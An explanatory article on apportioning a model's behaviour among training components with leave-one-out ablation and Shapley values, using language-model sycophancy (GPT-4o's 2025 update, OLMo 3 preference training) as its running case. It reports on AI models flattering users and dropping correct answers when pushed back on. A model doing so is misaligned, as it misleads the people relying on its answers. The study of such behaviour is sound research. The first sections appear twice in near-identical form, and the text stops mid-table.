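# Shapley values, ablation and datamodels for apportioning a model's behaviour among the parts of its training

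## Training components, behaviour scores and the question of shares

Training attribution means estimating how much of a trained model's behaviour comes from each part of its training, usually as one number per part. Researchers get these numbers by leaving a part out and retraining (leave-one-out ablation), by applying a game theory rule for dividing a joint result (the Shapley value), or by fitting a simple predictor to the results of many training runs (datamodels).

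Suppose a language model flatters its users, praising weak essays and giving up correct answers when someone objects. Its makers suspect a set of web documents full of gushing reviews (A), a set of human-written demonstrations of the assistant being warm (B), and a stage of training in which the model learned from people's choices between pairs of replies (C). They want to know how much of the flattery is due to each.

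OpenAI faced a case of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it fawned on users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy, partly by weakening an older reward signal that had kept it in check. OpenAI did not quantify any of this, and it is not obvious how one would. If the combination caused the problem, there is no ready-made way to divide it among the changes.

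### What counts as a component

A component is any part of training that developers can include or leave out. Most language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word-piece in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, to move the model towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward signal rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely.

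A component can be a whole stage, such as C, or a subset of the data inside a stage, such as A or B. It can also be an objective, meaning the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Objectives are easy to overlook because they normally come together with their data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after every stage. The model's preference stage raised from 12% to 32% the rate at which it drops a correct answer under pressure. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies from the same dataset produced less than half of that rise. Six other objectives that contrast a good reply with a bad one produced at least as much of the behaviour as the original did. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning does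 not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because that method also leaves out the rejected replies, which make up half of the text.

The analyst chooses how finely to divide training into components. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) let a "source" of data be a single example or a whole set, and in different experiments they valued individual patients' records and the pooled records of each of 22 British health centres.

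### Choosing the score

The behaviour score is a number that measures a behaviour, such as the percentage of flattering replies on a fixed test set. A good deal of the disagreement about where flattery comes from seems to start with the choice of score.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 before and after its preference stage. Like Blank and colleagues, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, and found rates of 60.5% before the stage and 63.8% after. The preference stage hardly matters on that score, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it is probably not the main cause of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). On the score that Blank and colleagues used, the stage more than doubles the behaviour. The two scores have nearly identical descriptions but come from different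 tests. Yang and colleagues asked the model mathematical and medical questions, then challenged its answers with four increasingly strong kinds of rebuttal, the strongest being tailored arguments with citations. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, followed by one of eleven short challenges. Both teams found that the rate fell slightly during the preference stage of Tülu 3, another open model.

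A single rate can also combine two quantities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that a model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the initial lead of the model's own answer. A model may therefore switch less often because its leads have grown, even though it gives the user's claim as much weight as before. They studied 13 open checkpoints (copies of models saved during training) and found that every model fresh from pretraining already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but present in every one that had gone through later stages. The share of sycophancy due to pretraining is therefore undefined until someone chooses which behaviour to score and how.

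### Coalitions and the value function

The remaining vocabulary comes mostly from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who produce something together might divide it. A coalition is a set of components used together in one training. The value function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ the behaviour score $v(S)$ that results from training with exactly those components. The marginal contribution of a component $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change it makes on joining:

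$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Game theorists normally require the empty coalition to have value zero, as Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022) do in their survey, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*. A behaviour score may be above zero even when every component is left out, because the model may still flatter a little. The shares then divide only the excess over that baseline. Ghorbani and Zou, who applied Shapley values to training data, were concerned with predictive accuracy, where higher is better, but the mathematics is the same when the score measures something unwelcome. They also stress that a source has no value independent of the learning algorithm, the score and the other data present.

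OLMo 3 provides an example of that dependence. Its preference data consist almost entirely of two blocks of 125,000 pairs each. In one block, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models to choose the preferred and rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained on each block separately. The judged block alone produced less than half of the full dataset's rise in sycophancy. The large-against-small block alone raised sycophancy to 35%, compared with 32% for the full dataset. The judged block therefore seems to add sycophancy when it is the only preference data and slightly reduce it when added to the other block, though the three-point reduction could be chance.

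## Training components, behaviour scores and the question of shares

Training attribution estimates how much of a trained model's behaviour comes from each part of its training, usually as one number per part. Researchers get these numbers by retraining the model without a given part (leave-one-out ablation), by applying a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result (the Shapley value), or by fitting a simple predictor to the results of many training runs (datamodels).

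Suppose a language model flatters its users by praising weak essays and giving up correct answers when someone objects. Its makers suspect a set of web documents full of gushing reviews (A), a set of human-written demonstrations of a warm assistant (B), and a stage of training in which the model learned from people's choices between pairs of replies (C). They want to know how much of the flattery is due to each.

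OpenAI faced a case of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. The company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly by weakening an older reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed, and if the combination caused the problem, it is not obvious how to divide the effect among them.

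### What counts as a component

A component is any part of training that developers can include or leave out. Most language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word-piece in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on prompts paired with good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model favour the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely.

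A component can be a whole stage, such as C, or a subset of the data within a stage, such as A or B. It can also be an objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower, which is easy to overlook because it normally comes with its data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy after every stage. After the preference stage, the rate at which the model drops a correct answer under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies from the same dataset produced less than half of that rise. Six other objectives that contrast a good reply with a bad one produced a rate at least as high as the original objective did. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't fully isolate the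 objective, because that method doesn't use the rejected replies and so also removes half of the text.

The analyst chooses how finely to divide the training into components. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) let a "source" of data be a single example or a whole set. In different experiments, they valued individual patients' records and the pooled records of each of 22 British health centres.

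### Choosing the score

The behaviour score measures the behaviour as a number, such as the percentage of flattering replies on a fixed test set. Much of the disagreement about where flattery comes from seems to start with how this score is defined.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 before and after its preference stage. When a user pushed back on a correct answer, the model abandoned it 60.5% of the time before the stage and 63.8% after. The stage made little difference on that score, and the team concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). On the score that Blank and colleagues used, the same stage more than doubles the behaviour. The two scores have nearly identical descriptions but come from different tests. Yang and colleagues asked mathematical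 and medical questions, then gave four escalating kinds of rebuttal, from a plain objection to one with a citation. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at first, followed by one of eleven short challenges. For Tülu 3, another open model, both teams saw the rate fall somewhat during the preference stage.

A single rate can also combine two quantities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, note that a model switches to the answer a user suggests only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the initial lead of the model's own answer. A model may therefore switch less often because its leads have grown, even though it gives the user's claim as much weight as before. Across 13 open checkpoints (copies of models saved during or after training), they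 found that every model fresh from pretraining already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from those models but present in every model that had gone through later stages. The share of sycophancy due to pretraining is therefore undefined until a score is chosen.

### Coalitions and the value function

The remaining vocabulary comes mostly from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who produce something together might divide it. A coalition is a set of components used together in one training. The value function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ the behaviour score $v(S)$ that results from training with exactly those components. The marginal contribution of a component $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change it makes on joining:

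$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Game theorists normally require the empty coalition to have value zero, and the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) does the same. A behaviour score may be above zero even for the empty coalition, because a model may flatter a little whatever its makers leave out. The amount to divide is then the excess over that baseline. Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to training data using predictive performance as the score, where higher is better, but the mathematics is the same when the score measures something unwelcome. They also stress that a source's value depends on the learning algorithm, the score and the other data present.

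OLMo 3 gives a real example of that dependence. Its preference data consist almost entirely of two blocks of 125,000 pairs. In one block, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models to pick the preferred and rejected ones. Blank and colleagues trained on each block separately. The judged block alone raised sycophancy by less than half as much as the full dataset did. The large-against-small block alone raised it to 35%, compared with 32% for the full dataset. The judged block therefore appears to increase sycophancy when it is the only preference data and to reduce it slightly when added to the other block, though the three-point reduction could be chance.

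### Seeds and potential outcomes

A model's behaviour depends partly on chance, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed sets these choices. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, a Google language model, that differed only in initial weights and data order. They did this because most published findings about such models rested on one or a few released checkpoints, and a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for another trained the same way with a different seed.

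That is the difference between a trained model and a training procedure. The procedure is the recipe that turns components and a seed into a model. *GRASP* (2026), a paper on attribution for pretraining data, spells out what such a recipe has to fix: the architecture, the distribution of initial weights, the optimiser, the number of updates and the policy for ordering the data. To describe the procedure, Sellam and colleagues average the score over seeds, and the value function does likewise. If $Y(S, s)$ is the score of the one model that coalition $S$ and seed $s$ produce, then

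$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,Y(S, s)\,] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y(S, s_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of seeds that someone was willing to pay for. Each of the 25 BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by present standards.

Differences between such scores can be read as causal effects. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, building on work by Donald Rubin, defined the effect of a treatment on a unit $u$ as the difference between two potential outcomes, $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, where $Y_t(u)$ is the unit's response under the treatment and $Y_c(u)$ is its response under the control condition. Each unit undergoes only one of the two conditions, so nobody observes the difference. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a fourth grader who has spent the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot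 also have spent it on the old one. One can compare a light switch's two positions by flicking it, but only by assuming that nothing else about the room changes between flicks.

If the unit is one training run with a given seed, it resembles the light switch more than the fourth grader, because a developer can go back to the same initial weights and train again without A. The assumption still matters, because removing documents changes which of the remaining texts fall into each batch, so the same seed no longer holds everything else fixed. With a large model, the second run is also often too expensive, and the missing outcome then stays unobserved, as it does for the fourth grader. Holland's statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by comparing the mean outcome of treated units with the mean outcome of others. A marginal contribution computed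 from $v$ is an average effect in this sense, taken over seeds.

Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without A" might mean a shorter training run with nothing in A's place, or a run of equal length on other documents. If A is a training stage, the alternative must also specify what happens in later stages. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a stage's effect using a counterfactual run that skips the stage's updates, then carries out all the later ones on the model it has at that point.

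### An invented example

The table below gives a value function for the flattering model. The numbers are invented, and later sections apply each method to them. When a component is missing, nothing replaces it. The rest of the training (ordinary web text and other demonstrations) stays the same in every row, so even the "none" row describes a working assistant.

| Components included | Flattering replies, $v(S)$ (%) |
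|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A (web documents) | 30 |
| B (demonstrations) | 30 |
| C (preference stage) | 0 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 60 |
| B and C | 60 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

A and B are interchangeable sources of flattery. Either one brings the score to 30, and adding the other changes nothing. Perhaps both teach the same habit of effusive praise, which the model needs to learn only once. C does nothing alone but doubles the score when either source is present. It may be that preference training mostly strengthens replies the model was already inclined to write, and that with neither source present it has no gushing replies to strengthen.

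The joint effects in this table are therefore not the sums of the separate effects, and the difference is called interaction. Real value functions will be noisier and will rarely show such clear patterns, but redundancy between A and B and amplification by C are the two patterns that make the methods disagree.

### What "due to A" can mean

In the bottom row, all three components are present and 60% of the replies contain flattery. The question "How much of that is due to A?" can mean at least three things.

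Asking how much component A contributes to a behaviour can mean asking how the model would behave without A. A developer who is thinking of deleting a set of documents wants to know this. Leave-one-out ablation answers the question for one component at a time by training the model without it. Datamodels predict the result for any combination of components, including combinations that nobody has trained on.

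The question can also be what share of the 60 points to assign to A, which is closer to accounting. No experiment can settle how to divide something that several parts produced jointly, so we need a rule and reasons for adopting it. Two people who accept every number in the table can still disagree about A's share if they disagree about what makes a division fair. Ghorbani and Zou considered how to compensate each patient if, for example, a thousand patients supply the records that train a model to detect heart disease. They argued that measuring a record's value by how much performance drops when it is removed does not meet reasonable conditions of fairness, and proposed the Shapley value instead.

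One can also ask how sensitive the particular model in use is to A. That model came from a single seed, perhaps an unusual one. Zhang and colleagues complain that most work on data attribution studies the "average model" expected from a dataset, and so offers little insight into a particular model with its own history. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the average result of retraining as an important target but not the only standard for explaining a given model. The usual approach here is single-run attribution, which computes scores from one trained model or its recorded training path. These scores are easy to mistake for forecasts about retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that influence functions, a popular single-run method, can in practice track a quantity other than the effect of leaving an example out and retraining.

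Nearly all methods use approximations, but they can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed this using a simple classifier of clothing images whose training has a single best solution, so that effects could be computed accurately. The ranking of which training examples mattered depended on whether examples were removed or given extra weight, and on whether the behaviour was measured by the loss on a test image or by the model's raw score for a class. Rankings from a single small update were almost uncorrelated with rankings from an infinitesimal change followed by re-optimisation. Li and colleagues argue that a disagreement shows that at least one of two methods is in error only if both use the same behaviour, intervention and retraining process, and that even then it does not show which one is wrong.

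## Leave-one-out ablation

If $N$ is the full set of components, the leave-one-out effect of component $i$, which developers measure by retraining without it, is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

where $N \setminus \{i\}$ means everything except $i$. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd, calls this the oldest and simplest measure of influence and traces it to Cook and Weisberg, who described it in 1982 under the name "case deletion diagnostics".

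The flattering model scores 60 with all three components. Removing only A or only B leaves the score at 60, so each has an effect of 0. Removing only C lowers the score to 30, so C's effect is 30.

These effects sum to 30, half of the 60 points. But if the makers remove A and B together, they lose all 60, because C alone gives 0.

### Overdetermination

An outcome is overdetermined when several sources are present and any one of them would have been enough. With C in place, either A or B is enough to bring the score to 60. A's effect of zero therefore means only that the rest of the pipeline produces the same score without A. It doesn't show that A played no part in the actual run, where the gushing reviews may have taught the model most of its habit. Makers who took the two zeros as proof that A and B played no part would remove only C, and 30% of the replies would still contain flattery.

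A real pipeline could easily have this kind of redundancy. Yang and colleagues found that in two of the three model families they examined, the preference data and the supervised fine-tuning data contained sycophancy at similar average rates. If both datasets reinforce the same habit, removing either one alone might change little. Yang and colleagues recommend curating data throughout the pipeline, because fixing only the preference stage may not be enough.

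The problem gets worse as the components get smaller. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses a setting in which training examples fall into groups of interchangeable members, and the learner needs at least one member of each group. Removing one member does no damage as long as another remains. If every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every example is therefore exactly zero, even though the model learned everything from those examples. Bai and Zhi don't claim that real data meet these assumptions literally, and near-duplicates would give small effects instead of exact zeros. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a toy example in which a small neural network separates two classes of points arranged in a few clusters. Only the point that had a cluster to itself received a non-zero value.

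Leave-one-out effects can also add up to more than the full pipeline's score. If the makers had never collected B, the full pipeline would be A and C, which also scores 60. Removing A would lower the score by 60 and removing C would lower it by 30, for a total of 90. Adding B to that pipeline leaves the score at 60 but cuts A's effect from 60 to 0.

### Adding one component to nothing

One can also measure the effect of adding each component on its own to a pipeline that has none of them. This add-one-in effect is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty coalition.

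| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one-in effect |
|---|---|---|
| A (web documents) | 0 | 30 |
| B (demonstrations) | 0 | 30 |
| C (preference stage) | 30 | 0 |

The two designs rank the components in opposite order. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first column measures the effect of removing each component from the finished pipeline, and the second measures what each component does without the others. The second column's sum of 60 matches the full pipeline's score only by coincidence, so it is not a reason to prefer that column. Add-one-in never uses the full pipeline's score, so the column would still sum to 60 if all three components together scored 45 or 90.

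*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes leave-one-out as an extreme case of a weighted average of marginal contributions, with all the weight on the coalition of all the other parts. Add-one-in is the opposite extreme, with all the weight on the empty coalition. Neither method gives any weight to the largest marginal contribution in the invented example, the 60 points that A adds when it joins C alone.

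OLMo 3's two blocks of preference data provide a real case of disagreement. According to an appendix to Blank and colleagues' paper, the sycophancy rate was 12.5% before the preference stage, 31.6% after training on the full preference dataset, 21.1% with only the judged block and 38.1% with only the large-against-small block.

| Block | Add-one-in effect (points) | Leave-one-out effect (points) |
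|---|---|---|
| Judged by GPT-4.1 | +8.6 | −6.5 |
| Large against small model | +25.6 | +10.5 |

Both designs rank the large-against-small block first, but they give the judged block's effect opposite signs. The total rise was 19.1 points, while the add-one-in effects sum to 34.2 and the leave-one-out effects to 4.0. The main text gives 35% where the appendix gives 38.1%, and using 35% would shrink the judged block's negative effect to about −3.4. The ablations are also not entirely clean, because the full dataset contains 10,000 multi-turn pairs that belong to neither block, and because a model that sees each pair once trains for only about half as long on a single block.

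### What "leave out" leaves open

Leaving out a component requires developers to decide, among other things, how long to train without it. If they delete the component and stop sooner, its measured effect combines the effect of what the data contained with the effect of how much of it there was. Blank and colleagues trained on random samples of the large-against-small block and found sycophancy rates of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Deleting enough of that block will therefore lower the rate, whichever pairs are removed. A fair test of particular pairs has to compare removing them with removing an equal number of random pairs.

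Alternatively, the developers can fill the gap with other data. This keeps training the same length, but the new data has its own effects. Suppose the makers of the flattering model replace A, the gushing reviews, with blunt criticism, and the score falls from 60 to 45. A's effect is then 15 relative to blunt criticism, but still 0 relative to no replacement. By Holland's argument, neither figure is the true effect.

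Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used a third option, leaving the unwanted examples in the training sequence but blocking their contribution to the weight updates. Every other example then arrived at the same step as before, so runs with the same seed remained comparable. The drawback is that some updates draw on fewer examples.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, raises a similar problem. The best learning rate depends on the data, so using the same one in both runs may not give a fair comparison. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. They ran three seeds for each setting. At one learning rate, the original DCLM gave better results, both in predicting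 held-out text and on a set of standard tests. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the result.

Their explanation considers a single update. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on held-out text and $H$ the curvature of that loss, the update changes the held-out loss by roughly

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

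The first term depends on whether the training data push the model in a useful direction. The second depends on curvature and grows with the square of $\eta$, so a dataset that does better than another at a small learning rate can do worse at a larger one. Wang and colleagues argue that developers should compare datasets with the learning rate tuned separately for each, since that is how companies train their final models. The tuned comparison is broader than the fixed one because it measures the effect of removing the data and then adjusting the recipe to suit. For a score such as flattery, the experimenter must also choose what to tune for. Developers would normally tune for general performance and accept whatever level of flattery results.

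Finally, the analyst has to decide whether to remove one item or a group. Removing A and B separately gives two zeros, while removing them together as "warm text" gives 60. Leave-one-out is especially poorly suited to single examples, because they have near-duplicates and their individual effects are very small. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, in one small network, the signal appears only in averages over very many runs. Ghorbani and Zou used leave-one-out values to search for mislabelled training examples in three datasets, with a different kind of model for each. The values worked reasonably well for logistic regression, but for the other two models they did about as well as checking examples at random.

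### Retraining with a known or suspected cause

Removal gives a clear result when the cause is concentrated in a few places. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) created such a case by using reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Selected replies earned a bonus reward if they contained "QZXBT", so the responsible part of training was known in advance. Retraining without those replies lowered the share of test prompts that produced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing an equal number of other replies changed nothing on any seed. A short round of supervised training on ten examples had already taught the model the association, so it was a second source of the behaviour. On the first seed, about 65% of the test prompts still produced "QZXBT" after the removal.

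Chen and colleagues searched ordinary pretraining data for the causes of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, for example, a later "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. They studied four models from the open Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and focused on the stretch of training in which these heads form. For the smallest model, that stretch covered 1,024,000 examples. They estimated each example's influence from gradients, without retraining, and selected the top 100,000. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of gibberish.

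Chen and colleagues tested those estimates by retraining. When they blocked the high-influence examples, the heads formed later or more weakly than normal, while blocking the same number of random examples had a negligible effect. Duplicating the high-influence examples made the heads form sooner than duplicating random ones did. To check whether any repetitive text would work as well, they also duplicated examples that matched the selected ones in repeated phrases, entropy and domain. This worked less well than duplicating the selected examples.

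The comparison with random examples makes this good evidence that the selected examples matter. Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary for the heads to develop, which seems too strong. The scores eventually converged to similar levels whether the examples were blocked or duplicated, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in the window were blocked at random. The selected examples were necessary for the heads to form on schedule. Their leave-one-out effect is large partway through training and close to zero later, so when to measure it is another hidden choice.

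### Sycophancy spread across a dataset

Blank and colleagues tried to find and remove the preference pairs responsible for OLMo 3's sycophancy, but saw no obvious cause in the data. Only 4% of the pairs contained multi-turn conversations, and an automated search found just 11 in which a user corrected the assistant on a fact. In those 11, both replies complied with the user's request, and the preferred one was simply better.

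They then tried a method that compares the model's internal activations before and after the preference stage, and looks for training pairs whose preferred and rejected replies differ in the same direction as the activations changed. Its inventors had earlier eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 pairs. Filtering out as many as 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

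The method may have chosen the wrong pairs. The random samples are better evidence because they don't depend on identifying the examples responsible. A model trained on 75,000 random pairs from the large-against-small block reached a sycophancy rate of 31.1%, almost the same as the 31.6% from the full dataset. Blank and colleagues conclude that one could remove over 70% of the data without affecting the behaviour. That 70% includes the whole judged block, which may have been reducing sycophancy, so other large removals might have a larger effect.

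If each pair contributed a tiny, independent share of the 19-point rise, removing a random 70% of the pairs should remove about 70% of the rise. It removed almost none, which suggests that the pairs can substitute for one another, as A and B can. The leave-one-out effect of each of the 260,000 pairs would then be too small to measure, and the sum of these effects would fall far short of 19 points.

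Replacing part of every pair worked much better than deleting pairs. In the original large-against-small block, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred replies and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had a 14-billion-parameter model write the rejected replies. Sycophancy was 15.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original pairing, and accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The contrast between the two models seems to have been the component that mattered. Every pair carried some of that contrast, so no selection of pairs would have isolated it.

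Sycophancy may be less diffuse in other datasets. Another selection method, which failed on OLMo 3's large-against-small data, did find pairs with an unusually strong effect in Tulu 2.5, a different preference dataset. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded the replies in three datasets of human preferences and found that the pressure to agree was localised. Its strength and even its direction varied with the topic and with whether the user's claim was valid. Removing a well-chosen subset might work there, though only retraining could confirm it.

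### Cost and use

Despite these difficulties, developers can use leave-one-out ablation to answer a definite question about their own pipeline, provided that they specify what replaces the missing component. They don't need a theory of fair division or an assumption that effects add up. Ghorbani and Zou rejected the method as a basis for paying people who supply data, but Wang and Jia show that it lacks only one of the Shapley value's defining properties. The missing property is that the shares sum to the total, and a developer can decide whether to delete A without it.

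With $n$ components and $k$ seeds, leave-one-out ablation takes $k(n+1)$ training runs, because each seed needs one run of the full pipeline and one without each component. The makers of the flattering model would need four runs per seed. Retraining without each example in a large dataset is infeasible, so researchers estimate those effects from gradients instead. To learn that A and B are substitutes, the makers would also have to remove both together, and testing every pair this way would take three more runs per seed. Those seven runs, plus one with none of the components, would fill in all eight rows of the value function.

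## The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value uses all eight rows of the table, while leave-one-out ablation uses only four. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. To compute it, we imagine adding the components one at a time in some order and credit each with the change in the score when it joins. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

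The flattering model has three components and therefore six orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The orders are used only to calculate credit, and the stages still run in their usual sequence, with pretraining before the preference stage. For the order C, A, B, the credit to A is the score of an ordinary pipeline with A and C minus the score of one with only C.

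Different orders often repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by coalition. With $n$ components in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three components, it is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/6 for each case in which one other component comes before $i$, and 1/3 when $i$ comes last. For A, this gives $\frac{30}{3} + \frac{0}{6} + \frac{60}{6} + \frac{0}{3} = 20$. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

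A, B and C receive equal shares even though A and B are substitutes and C only amplifies them. In a pipeline where each component adds 20 points whatever else is present, the shares are also 20, 20 and 20. Deleting A from that pipeline would lower its score from 60 to 40, whereas deleting A from the flattering model changes nothing. Someone who knows only the shares cannot tell the two pipelines apart.

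### Why only one rule fits

The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, which are conditions that a rule for dividing the score should satisfy:

- Dummy: if a component changes the score by the same amount $c$ whichever coalition it joins, its share is $c$.
- Symmetry: if two components make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, their shares are equal.
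- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of other scores, each component's share is the same weighted sum of its shares for those scores.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score of the full pipeline, minus the score of the empty coalition if that is not zero.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four. (The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists only three axioms, because the first of them covers both dummy and efficiency.)

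To see why, we can split the value function into interaction terms. The term for a coalition $T$, written $m(T)$, is what remains of $v(T)$ after subtracting the terms of all the smaller coalitions inside it. A and B each score 30 alone and also score 30 together, so their term is $30 - 30 - 30 = -30$, which is their redundancy. The term for A and C is $60 - 30 - 0 = 30$, which is the amplification.

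| Coalition $T$ | $m(T)$ | Amount to each member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | −30 | −15 |
| A and C | 30 | 15 |
| B and C | 30 | 15 |
| A, B and C | −30 | −10 |

Now imagine a value function that equals $m(T)$ whenever every member of $T$ is present, and zero otherwise. Components outside $T$ never change it, so by the dummy axiom they get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to $m(T)$. Each member therefore gets $m(T)/|T|$. The real value function is the sum of these simple ones, so by linearity

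$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

For A the sum is $30 - 15 + 15 - 10 = 20$, and for C it is $0 + 15 + 15 - 10 = 20$. The axioms determine the result of each step, so at most one rule can satisfy them. Averaging over orders satisfies them, so it is that rule.

One might object that this proof applies the axioms to artificial value functions that no training pipeline would produce. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply them to the subgames of the value function in question, which are the same function restricted to some of the components, and to sums and differences of those subgames. The makers of the flattering model would still have to accept the axioms for combinations of restricted versions of their own value function, but not for unrelated pipelines.

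### What the axioms assume about training

The dummy axiom is the easiest to accept. If a batch of documents adds three points of flattery to every possible combination, nearly everyone would credit it with three. The condition is strict, though, because the contribution must be the same in every combination. C adds nothing on its own but 30 points when A or B is present, so it is not a dummy. Confirming that a component is a dummy would require training with every coalition, and even then, random variation between seeds would make its measured contributions differ slightly.

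Symmetry is a stronger assumption than it looks, because parts that are interchangeable in the value function must get equal shares, however else they differ. A might be ten million scraped documents and B five thousand demonstrations that the makers commissioned, but they get equal shares because swapping them never changes the score. Their order in training doesn't affect the shares either, even though pretraining always comes before the demonstrations. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) relaxes symmetry for cases such as data that arrive in sequence.

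Linearity lets developers break a score down by test prompt. Suppose that the flattering model's test set has 100 prompts. On 30 of them, the model flatters whenever A or B is present. On another 30 it flatters only if C is present as well, and on the remaining 40 it never flatters. This reproduces every row of the original table, and the shares are as follows:

| Test prompts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
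| 30 that need A or B | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 30 that need A or B, and also C | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 40 that never get flattery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
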